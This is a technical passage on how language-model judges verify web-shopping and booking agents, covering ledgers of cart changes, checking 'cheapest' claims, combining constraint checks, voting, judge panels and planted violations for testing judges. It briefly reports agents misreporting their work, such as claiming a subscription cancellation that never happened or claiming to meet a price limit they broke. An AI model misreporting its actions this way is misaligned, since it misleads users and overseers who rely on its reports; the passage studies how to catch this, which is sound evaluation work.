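Even a good check will produce many false alarms, because side effects are rare. The Universal Verifier found side effects in 0.2% to 2% of runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark. At 2%, a check that flags 90% of the affected runs and 5% of the others would flag 18 real cases and 49 false ones in 1,000 runs.

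The wording of the question may also matter. Almost any stray click could count as an "unnecessary action that could lead to" a side effect. Rosset and colleagues instead look for a lasting change, such as a purchase or an enrolment, which a judge can check against the final state.

### Reading the cart, keeping a ledger and comparing before and after

The most direct remedy is to read the final cart or database. A program can multiply three packs by six cans and compare the result with twelve. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* names tau-bench and AppWorld as benchmarks whose databases allow such checks, but describes these systems as costly to build. Instead, it has a language model read the whole run and infer a structured record of the final state. This requires no database, but the model may make the same mistakes as a judge, such as treating "set to two" as "add two".

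On a live shopping site, the developer usually has no access to the database. The system can instead open the cart page after the agent's last action and save the product names, pack sizes and quantities as text.

If no single page shows the result, the developer can keep a ledger of changes. Each entry records the item, the pack size, and the quantity before and after the action. The quantity after one action should equal the quantity before the next. If they differ, a change was not recorded, and the judge should look for it instead of trusting the total.

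The judge should read the ledger's quantities from the pages rather than infer them from the clicks. *Debugging code world models* (2026), which tested a model that predicts how a program's variables change, gives some indirect support for this. With correct actions and the full state at every step, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 steps, but its accuracy collapsed after 64 steps when it had to generate the actions itself.

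A free-text ledger of changes may not help a judge. NNetNav, one of the judges that Lù and colleagues tested, receives a model's description of what changed between pages. Its precision was 52.5%, while a simpler judge based on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 67.7% when given the log and the final accessibility tree. The judges also differed in other ways. For example, NNetNav rates runs from 1 to 5 and accepts those that score at least 4.

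Zhang and colleagues propose showing the judge the cart before and after it changes, but they haven't tested this. They expect that adding scoring categories alone would help a judge label the faults it notices, but would help it catch few of the faults it misses across turns.

| Item | Before | After | Change | Change the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparkling water, six-pack | 0 | 3 | +3 | +2 |
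| Delivery subscription | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Oat milk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison shows both the extra pack and the subscription, even though no checklist entry mentions a subscription. It also shows that the oat milk was already in the cart, so the judge won't blame the agent for it. It won't show changes the agent made outside the cart, such as a newsletter sign-up, so the developer has to decide in advance which parts of the account to compare.

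## Checking "cheapest", "newest" and other superlatives

A judge can check a price, a date or a quantity by looking at what the agent chose. To check a superlative, it has to compare that choice with every alternative, and most of the alternatives appear only in earlier search results. This is why "the cheapest that qualifies" was the only entry left open in the Lisbon checklist.

### One cheaper room or a complete search

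Let *R* be the set of rooms on offer, *p*(*x*) the total price of room *x*, and *c* the room the agent booked. Let *Q*(*x*) mean that room *x* meets all the user's other constraints. The two price constraints are then

under €450: *p*(*c*) < 450

cheapest: for every *x* in *R*, if *Q*(*x*) then *p*(*x*) ≥ *p*(*c*)

The first formula means that the booked room costs less than €450, and the second means that no qualifying room costs less than the booked one. The first involves only *c*, so the booked room's page is enough to check it, but the second covers every room in *R*.

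It takes much less evidence to refute the claim that an agent chose the cheapest qualifying room than to confirm it. If the site offers 80 rooms, one screenshot of a cheaper qualifying room proves that the agent chose wrongly. But if a judge has seen 79 rooms and found no cheaper one that qualifies, it still can't confirm that the agent chose correctly, because the last room might be cheaper and also qualify.

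The formula doesn't require the booked room itself to qualify, because the other checklist entries cover that. The Lisbon booking could therefore break the price limit and the cancellation deadline without settling whether it met "cheapest". The formula also allows ties. If two qualifying rooms cost €431, either is a correct choice, but a benchmark that stores only one as the answer would reject the other.

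Some tasks ask for a position other than first. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 websites, gives the second-lowest bid as an example. The judge should expect to find one bid lower than the answer, and would need to find two to refute it.

### Evidence that would confirm the choice

To confirm that a room is the cheapest, a judge needs evidence that the agent's search covered every candidate.

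| Evidence | For the Lisbon booking | How a cheaper room could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that match the other constraints | Right city, dates and guests; free cancellation; rating of at least 8.5 | A filter for ratings of 9 and above hides a room rated 8.7 |
| A sort on the right figure | Total with taxes, lowest first | The site sorts by price before tax |
| The top of the full list | Every result from the first down to the chosen room | The agent starts on page two |
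| Unusual listings accounted for | Sponsored rooms compared on price, missing taxes added | A sponsored room appears first and looks like the cheapest |

A filter that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide. If the room must be rated at least 8.5 and the site offers only "8+" and "9+", the agent should choose "8+" and skip any room rated below 8.5. A free-cancellation filter may also let through rooms with the wrong cancellation deadline. The agent then has to open the rooms in order of price until it finds one that qualifies, and the judge needs evidence of why the agent rejected each cheaper room.

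Suppose the Lisbon site sorts by price before tax and shows these rooms first. The second and third meet all the user's other constraints.

| Position | Listed price | Tax added later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (booked) | €418 | €44 | €462 |
| 2 | €426 | €12 | €438 |
| 3 | €431 | None, already included | €431 |

The agent picked the top result from a correctly sorted list, but that room is the most expensive of the three. A judge that only checks whether the agent sorted by price will mark "cheapest" as met.

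The list is still useful if taxes and fees can only raise a price, because no room can then cost less than its listed price. Once the agent has found a qualifying room for €431 in total, it can stop at the first room with a listed price above €431. A judge can apply the same rule to the screenshots. The rule fails if the site applies a discount at checkout.

Other superlatives also depend on which measure the site uses. "Newest" could mean the latest release date or the latest page update, and "nearest" could mean the shortest walk or the shortest straight-line distance.

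### Judges that look for a sort

Some judges replace this search for alternatives with a simpler check. In the WebJudge prompt for their own benchmark, Xue and colleagues require the agent to use the site's sort function for words such as "cheapest", "newest" and "closest", unless the page already displays all the available items, in which case the agent only has to pick the right one. Their general-purpose version of the prompt has the same rule without the exception.

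This rule can lead a judge to reject correct runs and pass incorrect ones. An agent that reads all twelve results and picks the one with the lowest price has found the cheapest item, but a judge following the general-purpose prompt may reject the run because the agent never sorted the list. The same judge may pass an agent that sorts by price and then picks the wrong item.

Dong and colleagues use a somewhat looser rule in their own judge, NavEval, which accepts a sort "or otherwise unambiguous extremum selection". NavEval also receives better evidence of sorting. It receives the requests that the browser sent to the website, along with the agent's actions, the addresses of the pages it visited and the last screenshot. The requests can show which filters and sort order the agent applied, even if no screenshot does.

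With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judging model, NavEval's verdicts matched people's on 91.2% of runs by five agents, compared with 81.0% for WebJudge. Most of the runs failed, so a program that always answered "failure" would have matched on roughly 70% to 78%, depending on which of the benchmark's two main task sets the figures cover. NavEval still matched on 87.8% when the requests were not cleaned up, which suggests that most of its advantage comes from the requests themselves.

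The results cover all kinds of task, so they don't show how well NavEval handles superlatives. A request to sort by price may not show whether that price includes tax. NavEval also receives only one screenshot, so if a run ends on the chosen item's page, the screenshot won't show a cheaper item in the results list.

### The Porsche case

Rosset and colleagues report a case in which an agent's correct filters and sorting misled a person. The task asked for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several constraints. The agent filtered for certified pre-owned cars from 2019 or later within 200 miles, sorted them by price from low to high, and then chose one.

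An annotator hired through Browserbase at first trusted the run's result because the agent had set up the search correctly. The Universal Verifier rejected it, with the explanation that a cheaper listing was still visible in the filtered results, so the agent had picked the wrong car. The annotator accepted this and later wrote that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step".

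The judge needed only one screenshot to reject this run, because it showed the counterexample, a cheaper car than the one the agent chose. In a list sorted by price from low to high, any cheaper car should appear above the chosen one, so a judge can start by checking those listings. It still has to confirm that the cheaper car meets the other requirements. The annotator's account doesn't give either price or explain why the agent passed over the cheaper car.

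The case shows that a judge can catch this error when a person misses it, but it is a single example. The verifier's separate search for screenshots on each constraint probably helped, since a results page is clearly relevant to "cheapest". Its checklists may also help. For the Jakarta hotel task, the improved checklist has one entry for running the search correctly and another for finding the lowest-priced hotel, so a correct search followed by a wrong choice gets points only for the search.

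In Rosset and colleagues' work, an AI research agent that revised the verifier's prompts added a "superlative check" together with three other changes, and agreement with people got worse. The agent then removed the check and kept the other three changes, but the result was still worse than the best earlier run. A repeat of that earlier version showed that its score had been partly luck, and the agent later adopted the three changes without the check. Because the check was never tested by itself, its effect is unknown.

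### Benchmarks with "cheapest" tasks

A developer can find the right answer to a "cheapest" task by fixing the set of products, deciding which ones qualify, and having a program compare their prices. *WebMall* (2025) fixes the set with four simulated shops, and its tasks include finding the cheapest white Xbox with at least 512 GB of storage. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, counts 4,421 product offers and 26 cheapest-product tasks out of 91. Deciding which products qualify isn't always simple, as in a WebMall task that asks for the cheapest offer for each "mid-tier" Nvidia graphics card in the 4000 series.

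The set of candidates also depends on the instruction. The lowest price in one of the four shops may not be the lowest across all four. The Lisbon user didn't name a booking site, so "cheapest" could mean the cheapest on the site the agent used or the cheapest anywhere. No run could confirm that a price was the cheapest anywhere, so a checklist should state which sites count.

On live websites, the right answer can change between the agent's run and the judge's check. Xue and colleagues reviewed 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older benchmark, and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated reference solution. For a superlative, a single new listing or price change can make a stored answer wrong. If a €420 room appears an hour after the agent books one for €431, the agent made no mistake. The system should therefore save the results page during the run so that the judge can compare prices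 from that time.

Superlatives over a combination of items are much harder to confirm. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) describes an agent that has to find the best set of seven pieces of furniture within one budget. The click-based agent added items one at a time until it exceeded the budget, leaving some categories empty and skipping cheaper items that would have fitted. With 20 candidates in each category, there are 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, possible sets, so no sorted page can show that one is the best. The paper proposes that the agent instead retrieve prices and ratings as structured data and write a program to compare combinations. A judge could run a similar program on the saved data.

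No one seems to have published error rates for judges on superlative tasks alone, but Operator's many filter and sorting errors suggest that agents often get such tasks wrong.

### When a judge should answer "cannot be determined"

If the run shows neither a cheaper qualifying room nor a complete search, the accurate answer is "can't tell", but many judges have no way to give it. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents' work, one prompt requires the judge to end with either "TRUE" or "FALSE". *Agent-as-a-Judge* argues that a judge without the evidence it needs falls back on its prior beliefs. Such a judge could accept a room as the cheapest because its price looks low.

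Other judges treat missing evidence as failure. One of the Universal Verifier's rules gives the example of an agent asked for the highest-ranked team in the NHL's Western Conference. The agent checked the Central Division but never opened the Pacific Division, so the run would fail even if the agent happened to name the right team.

*EVIDENT* (2026), a study of whether agents' answers rest on evidence, reports a false rejection. Its default judge, a Qwen model, rejected a correct answer because the agent hadn't opened a city's alerts page. A Gemini judge did the same, while a GPT judge and the human annotator accepted the answer. In another case, the Qwen judge accepted claims about photos that the evidence didn't fully support. The human label for that run was a success with ungrounded claims, which separates whether the result was correct from whether the evidence supported what the agent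 said.

*DeReAct* (2026) has its judge decide, without seeing the reference answer, whether the information in the trajectory fully justifies the agent's answer. For the Lisbon booking, a developer could similarly ask the judge whether it found a cheaper room and, as a separate question, whether the search was complete.

How a developer scores "cannot be determined" greatly affects the error rates. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a judge checks 100 runs in which "cheapest" is the only constraint in doubt.

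| True result | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Judge: cannot be determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 runs found the cheapest | 24 | 4 | 12 |
| 60 runs did not | 3 | 39 | 18 |

The same answers produce very different scores.

| Treatment of the 30 open runs | False acceptance | False rejection | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as success | 35% | 10% | 63% |
| Count as failure | 5% | 40% | 89% |
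| Leave out | 7% | 14% | 89% |
| Send to a reviewer who is always right | 5% | 10% | 92% |

If open runs count as successes, the judge accepts 21 of the 60 failed runs instead of 3. Counting them as failures keeps that number at 3, but the judge then rejects 12 more correct runs. Leaving them out makes both error rates look fairly low, but those rates cover only the 70 runs the judge decided. A judge could lower them further by deciding only the ten easiest runs. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether records of agents' decisions contain enough evidence to answer questions about them, requires anyone who uses a language-model judge to report how often it disagrees or abstains.

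Dong and colleagues count a run with missing evidence as a failure. NavEval gives these runs a confidence score between 0.40 and 0.50 and clear failures a score between 0.10 and 0.39, so a developer can count the runs with missing evidence separately or send them for review.

This works only if the judge notices that evidence is missing. In one of Mohammadi's simulated support runs, the agent claimed that it had also cancelled a subscription, but the record showed no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps and called the run correct with a confidence of 0.92. Asking the same judge three times and taking a vote didn't solve the problem. Of the vote's 42 misses on unsupported claims, 32 were runs that the judge never flagged. A judge that overlooks an unsupported "this is the cheapest option" in the same way would never reach the third answer.

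For a benchmark or a training reward, counting open cases as failures is the safer default if false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. The developer should report how many open cases there are, since many may be correct runs with poor records. The judge should also name the missing evidence, for example "no screenshot shows the results above the chosen room", so that the system can look for that page before giving a verdict. Lù and colleagues similarly gave the AGENTREWARDBENCH annotators access to the websites when screenshots weren't enough. On a live booking site, any repeated search has to happen soon after the run, before prices change.

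## Combining the checks into one verdict

After a judge checks each constraint, it needs a rule for combining the results into a verdict. The Lisbon user wanted every condition met, so the natural rule is to accept the booking only if every check passes. Under that rule, the verdicts can become less reliable as the checklist grows, even if the judge stays equally good at each check.

### When every check has to pass

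Suppose an agent meets each constraint with probability *q*. The judge misses each violation with probability *m* and wrongly marks each met constraint as violated with probability *f*. Assume for now that all these events are independent.

A single check can pass because the agent met the constraint and the judge agreed, which has probability *q*(1 − *f*), or because the agent broke it and the judge missed the violation, which has probability (1 − *q*)*m*. The judge accepts work with *n* constraints when all *n* checks pass:

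P(accepted) = [*q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*m*]ⁿ

P(accepted and fully correct) = [*q*(1 − *f*)]ⁿ

Precision is the second divided by the first:

precision = [*q*(1 − *f*) / (*q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*m*)]ⁿ

The table uses *q* = 0.9, *m* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.05, which makes the fraction in brackets 0.855/0.895, or about 0.955.

| Constraints | Work that is fully correct | Correct work rejected | Work with exactly one violation accepted | All faulty work accepted | Precision |
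|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 10% | 38% | 37% | 91% |
| 5 | 59% | 23% | 33% | 29% | 80% |
| 8 | 43% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 69% |
| 10 | 35% | 40% | 25% | 19% | 63% |

Precision falls from 91% to 63% as the number of constraints rises from two to ten, even though the judge accepts a smaller share of the faulty runs. With two constraints, 810 of 1,000 runs are fully correct, and the judge accepts 731 of them along with 70 of the 190 faulty runs. With ten, only 349 runs are fully correct, and the judge accepts 209 of them along with 121 of the 651 faulty runs. A developer who looks only at accepted runs will find more faults as instructions get longer, and may wrongly conclude that the judge is getting worse at checking.

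When work violates exactly one constraint, the judge is less likely to accept it if the list is longer, because the judge must miss the violation and raise no false alarm on the other constraints. The probability of acceptance is *m*(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹, where *m* is the chance of missing a violation, *f* is the chance of a false alarm on a constraint that was met, and *n* is the number of constraints. With ten constraints, the judge catches the violation in 60% of this work and rejects another 15% only because of a false alarm, for a total of 75% rejected.

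With ten constraints, the judge would have to cut its miss rate from 40% to about 9% to reach 90% precision. A better agent would also raise precision, and if it met each constraint 98% of the time, the same judge would have a precision of 92%. Precision measured on one agent's runs therefore doesn't apply to another's.

The formula assumes that *m* and *f* stay the same as the list grows. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that this assumption can fail for long runs. They had judges check requirements against research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding agents averaging 49,400. When one call contained four or five requirements, every model lost accuracy on the coding records, often by 10 points or more. On the reports, accuracy changed only slightly, up in some cases and down in others. A judge that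 checks a long run in one call may lose precision faster than the table shows.

### When errors come together

Real errors are not independent, and how this affects the combined verdict depends on whose errors they are. The table shows two extreme cases, each with ten constraints and the same average error rates.

| Case | Correct work rejected | Faulty work accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
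| All errors independent | 40% | 19% | 63% |
| Judge's errors come together | 5% | 38% | 57% |
| Agent's violations come together | 40% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

In the second row, the judge misses either every violation in a run or none, and it raises false alarms on either every met constraint or none. It rejects far less correct work, but a second or third violation no longer gives it another chance to catch a faulty run. In the third row, the agent either meets all ten constraints or breaks all ten, so the judge has ten chances to catch a faulty run. Near misses are hard to catch partly because they break few constraints, which gives the judge few chances.

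A judge's errors might occur together because of the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the correlation between judges' scores for an essay on different criteria, after a statistical adjustment. It averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. When people and judges used the same scoring scheme, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two human raters. The effect therefore seems real but no worse in models than in people, at least for essays.

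Scores on different criteria also move together because work that is good in one way tends to be good in others. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five reasoning criteria correlated at 0.45 to 0.74 across 210 attempts. These figures don't show how much of the correlation comes from the quality of the work and how much from a halo effect in the judging.

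*iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 133 phone tasks with an average of 8.4 criteria each, indirectly tests the independence assumption. The share of runs that met every criterion was within about 2.3 points of the pass rate from a single overall verdict. If the per-criterion judge had independently raised false alarms on each criterion 5% of the time, it would have rejected about 35% of the correct runs, and the two pass rates would probably have differed by more. False alarms were probably rarer or more clustered than that, unless the overall judge was just as strict.

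When a single "yes" is enough, errors accumulate toward false passes instead. *iOSWorld* also tried judging each screenshot separately and keeping the best score for each criterion. This was more lenient than judging the whole run and agreed less with people, with a kappa of 0.51 to 0.61 instead of 0.77. If a judge wrongly credits a criterion in 2% of screenshots, and these errors are independent, it will credit that criterion at least once in 64% of runs with 50 screenshots. Taking the best score also ignores later changes. If the task called for twelve cans, a cart that held twelve at step 20 and eighteen at the end would pass.

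### Averages and pass marks

Many systems average the checks instead. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging as the default way to turn a judge's answers into a training reward. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, uses a weighted average, in which *y*ᵢ is 1 if the report meets requirement *i* and *w*ᵢ is the importance that annotators gave it:

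score = (*w*₁*y*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

An average of the checks is useful for ranking attempts but risky when a developer adds a pass mark. With equal weights and a pass mark of 0.8, an attempt can violate one of five constraints, or two of ten, and still pass.

A pass mark can also let a response through when the judge catches one violation but misses another. A judge that catches both faults in the Lisbon booking gives it 0.75 and fails it. A judge that catches the price but misses the deadline gives it 0.875, and the booking passes even though the judge found it over budget. If every check had to pass, catching either fault would be enough to fail the booking.

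The next table applies both rules to the earlier example with ten constraints and independent errors. Precision still means the share of accepted work that meets all ten.

| Rule | Correct work rejected | Work with exactly one violation accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten checks must pass | 40% | 25% | 63% |
| At least eight must pass | 1% | 95% | 37% |

Averaging the checks almost never rejects correct work, because one or two false alarms aren't enough to change the verdict. But it also accepts nearly all work with one violation. A more accurate judge wouldn't fix this, because the average would accept all such work even if every check were judged correctly.

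*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) raises a different objection to plain averages. They give an uncertain judgment about tone as much influence as a near-certain one about length, so the paper proposes weights that reflect each judgment's uncertainty. For a booking, though, a constraint that is hard to check may be the one the user cares about most. If a judge is unsure about the cancellation deadline, looking for better evidence would be safer than giving the deadline less weight, which makes a violation easier to overlook.

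### Making only some constraints decisive

A developer can also require every essential constraint and average the rest. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, gives a score of zero if any mandatory criterion fails. Otherwise the score is

0.40 + 0.35 × (share of good-to-have criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of ideal criteria met)

*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, sorts its criteria into four levels of severity. An attempt passes if it meets every criterion in the top two levels, "crux" and "critical", even if it fails others. The median task has 22 criteria. If an attempt had to meet all 22, and the judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each one, it would reject 68% of fully correct attempts. Requiring fewer criteria for a pass reduces these false rejections.

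*GDP.xlsx* (2026), which tests models on spreadsheets, instead requires a response to meet every criterion, with an average of about 11 per task. In 39 of its 70 tasks, one criterion requires every item in a set and another forbids any extra item, so a response can't pass by listing extra items.

The rule for combining checks can change how far apart two agents appear. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* reports a strict and a relaxed version of the same score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.5 on the strict version and 50.2 on the relaxed one, while o3-deep-research scored about 61.5 on both. The lead of o3-deep-research over Opus was therefore half as large on the relaxed version, though the order of the three agents stayed the same. At least one criterion scored zero in 29 of 70 attempts by Opus and 7 of 70 by o3-deep-research.

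The choice also matters when verdicts serve as training rewards. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick with three rewards and measured how often its responses met every criterion. Before training, the average over three kinds of instruction was 51.4%.

| Reward | Single message | Several turns | System prompt | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all criteria pass, otherwise 0 | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
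| Share of criteria that pass | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Half of each | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 55.7% |

He and colleagues conclude that a stricter reward works better, with the mixed reward in between. But the mixed reward's three scores average 52.8%, not the reported 55.7%. The reported figure is identical to the first score and may be a copying error. If so, the mixed reward did worst. Rewarding the share of criteria met also worked best for conversations of several turns. And the test counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favours a reward that does the same. The result is modest evidence for requiring every check to pass during training.

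### How strict each check should be

A developer also has to decide what counts as meeting a constraint. The Universal Verifier's standard is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, which allows small rounding in prices. Rosset and colleagues assume that this judgment should follow the user's main intent. For example, they assume a user who asks for a restaurant table through Resy would usually be satisfied with one through OpenTable, although their list of agent errors includes silently switching platforms. They do not excuse an extra warranty or invented information.

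Rosset and colleagues allowed this leniency because their verifier had been failing runs over trifles, such as an agent's unsupported remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. Telling the verifier to separate such points from critical failures was one of the changes behind their largest gains in agreement with people. The AI research agent that later revised the prompts added a similar test of whether a reasonable user would find the output useful, which corrected more than ten false rejections.

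*KWBench* argues for exact compliance because a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well written it is, and partial credit rewards fluent writing while hiding the error. A judge also rarely knows why a user set a constraint. The Lisbon user's employer might refuse to reimburse anything at or above €450, and the person who asked for Resy might have a voucher that works only there.

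The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If an agent reports a $5.95 price as $6, the user still pays $5.95, whereas the Lisbon user pays €12 too much. It makes sense to forgive an approximate description while holding the agent to the user's limits on what it buys. The main disagreement is over conditions such as the booking platform, which a user may have mentioned in passing or meant strictly.

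A developer can settle some of these cases in the checklist. Some criteria in *GDP.xlsx* state a tolerance, and the judge in *LifeSearch* accepts approximate numbers only where the requirement permits them. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) labels each criterion as a hard rule or a principle before the judge sees the response. For Lisbon, the price entry could read "under €450, no tolerance". The judge then doesn't have to decide how much the user would forgive, and every run applies the same standard.

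Telling the judge to be strict has less predictable effects. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that required each constraint to be explicitly and completely satisfied. On coding records, balanced accuracy rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 points for GPT-OSS-120B, but fell by 9.2 points for Kimi K2.6. They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, yet Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six models in this test. The strict prompt may help judges that are too lenient and harm those that are already strict, but the published changes don't separate misses from false alarms. The test also used only a fifth of the benchmark, roughly 170 coding items.

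A model's strictness can also depend on the material it judges. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements when judging coding records but accepted partial reasoning and near matches in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps in coding records but was strict about facts and formatting in reports.

### Replacing the model behind the judge

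A stronger model may catch more violations only because it rejects more work. Rosset and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4o in WebVoyager's judge and o4-mini in WebJudge with GPT-5.2, while keeping the prompts and screenshot selection the same. The balanced accuracies in the table follow from the two error rates.

| Judge and test set | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Balanced accuracy |
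|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, 140 runs | 45% → 10% | 24% → 44% | 65.5% → 73.0% |
| WebVoyager's judge, 106 runs | 60% → 28% | 12% → 18% | 64.0% → 77.0% |
| WebJudge, 140 runs | 22% → 7% | 33% → 57% | 72.5% → 68.0% |
| WebJudge, 106 runs | 40% → 26% | 12% → 29% | 74.0% → 72.5% |

WebVoyager's judge became stricter and better at telling success from failure when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o. The rates on the first set imply 81 successful runs and 59 failed ones. With GPT-4o, the judge accepted about 62 of the successes and 27 of the failures. With GPT-5.2, it accepted about 45 of the successes and 6 of the failures. Its precision rose from about 70% to 88%, but the number of successful runs it rejected also rose, from about 19 to 36.

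WebJudge mainly became stricter. It accepted fewer failures on both sets, but its false rejections rose by more than its false acceptances fell. The upgrade therefore helped only the other judge, though both would have looked much better on false acceptance rate alone.

Models also differ in strictness within the Universal Verifier. Using the same checklists on the 140 runs, GPT-5.2 accepted none of the failed runs and rejected 28% of the successful ones, while GPT-5.1 accepted 12% and rejected 14%. GPT-5.1 agreed better with people overall (kappa of 0.74 versus 0.68). A developer might prefer GPT-5.2 for collecting training examples but might do better with GPT-5.1 for estimating an agent's success rate.

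### Reasoning and repeated votes

A judge can also use more computation for each verdict, by reasoning longer or by taking the majority of several answers. Wen and colleagues tested both methods on IF-RewardBench, using the ranking correlation described earlier.

| Setting | Qwen-3-32B, checklist | Qwen-3-32B, overall | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no reasoning | 0.253 | 0.106 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
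| One answer, with reasoning | 0.285 | 0.129 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Majority of 3 | 0.298 | 0.147 | 0.460 | 0.297 |
| Majority of 5 | 0.296 | 0.165 | 0.484 | 0.302 |
| Majority of 7 | 0.298 | 0.163 | 0.484 | 0.304 |
| Majority of 9 | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.480 | 0.293 |

Reasoning helped in every column. Adding voting then raised scores by less than reasoning had when the judges used a checklist, but by more when they judged overall. Nearly all the gain from voting came by the fifth vote, and nine votes did slightly worse than seven. Even GLM-4.6's best result, 0.484, is well below the 0.609 that Gemini-3-Pro reached with one answer. Peng and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes, and the gains were larger on coding records than on reports.

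Arithmetic helps explain why voting has a limit. If a judge errs with probability *e* on each independent run, the majority of three answers is wrong with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³. A 5% false alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but a 40% miss rate falls only to 35%. If the judge misses a particular violation 60% of the time, voting raises the miss rate to 65%, and if it misses the violation every time, voting makes no difference.

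In the earlier example with ten constraints, taking three votes on each check would cut the share of correct work rejected from 40% to 7% and raise precision from 63% to 68%. But the judge would also accept 33% of work with one violation, up from 25%, because fewer false alarms on the other checks would reject that work by accident. Voting therefore mainly protects correct work, and a developer who wants to catch more violations would gain more from better evidence or separate checks.

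### Panels of different models

Different models might make different mistakes, so a panel could catch violations that one judge always misses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. The number of effective votes from *k* judges is

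effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, nine judges give 2.18 effective votes, and even an unlimited number would give only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. A third of the items were ones on which people disagreed strongly, so the judges might share fewer errors on a clear price limit.

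Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern when judges scored work against criteria. They took the most confident errors of Jev, a cheap classifier, and checked three language-model judges' verdicts on the same items. The judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two models' errors was only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all the errors either model makes, judges with the same error rates but independent errors would overlap by about 4% and 7%. The three models make many different mistakes, but they share several times more than chance would produce.

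A developer can use those differences by rejecting work if any judge flags a violation. In the example with ten constraints, applying this rule to two judges whose errors are independent would raise precision from 63% to 82%, but it would reject 64% of correct work. Both effects would be smaller if the judges' errors were correlated.

### People miss violations too

Human judges make the same kinds of mistakes. On Peng and colleagues' coding records, individual human labels had a balanced accuracy of 90.5% against the final agreed labels, compared with 89.4% for GPT-5.4. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% and people scored 94.5%.

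The annotators who labelled the 106 web runs for Rosset and colleagues changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons. Of these 34 changes, 31 went from success to failure. One annotator wrote that the misses often happened in the "last mile", when an agent followed a sensible process but chose the wrong item or never returned the answer. Language-model judges overlook near misses in the same way.

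Even after reading the verifier's reasons, the annotators did not always accept its verdicts. It had rejected about a third of the runs they then counted as successful. The annotators also still disagreed with each other on some runs. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 79.6% of runs before reading the reasons and 82.5% afterwards, while their kappa fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53.

Some of the changes may still reflect deference to the verifier. The annotators saw only its real verdicts, so there is no measure of how often they would have accepted a false one. Showing some annotators a convincing argument for a deliberately wrong verdict would measure this.

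## Testing a judge before relying on its verdicts

People also overlook near misses, so a developer can't measure how many violations a judge overlooks by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts alone. If both overlook a violation, the comparison counts it as agreement. The developer needs cases where the violation is known in advance, and a simple way to make them is to take a correct response and change the instruction so the response violates it.

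### Planting a violation

Suppose an agent has booked a Lisbon room for a total of €430, meeting every constraint, including a price limit of €450. If the developer lowers the limit in the instruction to €420 and leaves the trajectory unchanged, the booking is €10 over the limit. All the pages and prices are real, and the price limit is the only constraint the booking breaks, so a judge that accepts it has missed a violation.

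After the edit, a judge could reject the run without checking the total, because the agent may have filtered for "under €450", which no longer matches the instruction. Setting the limit to €440 tests for this, because the filter doesn't match that limit either but the booking still meets it.

| Limit in the instruction | Correct verdict | What the case measures |
|---|---|---|
| €450 (unchanged) | Success | False rejections |
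| €440 | Success | Rejections caused by the edit |
| €425 | Failure, 1.2% over | Misses on a tiny violation |
| €420 | Failure, 2.4% over | Misses on a small violation |
| €300 | Failure, 43% over | Misses on an obvious violation |

The agent's closing message can also reveal the edit if it mentions "your €450 limit". In a real failure, the agent would more likely claim to have met the limit it broke. The developer can test one version without the message and another in which the message claims the room is within the new limit.

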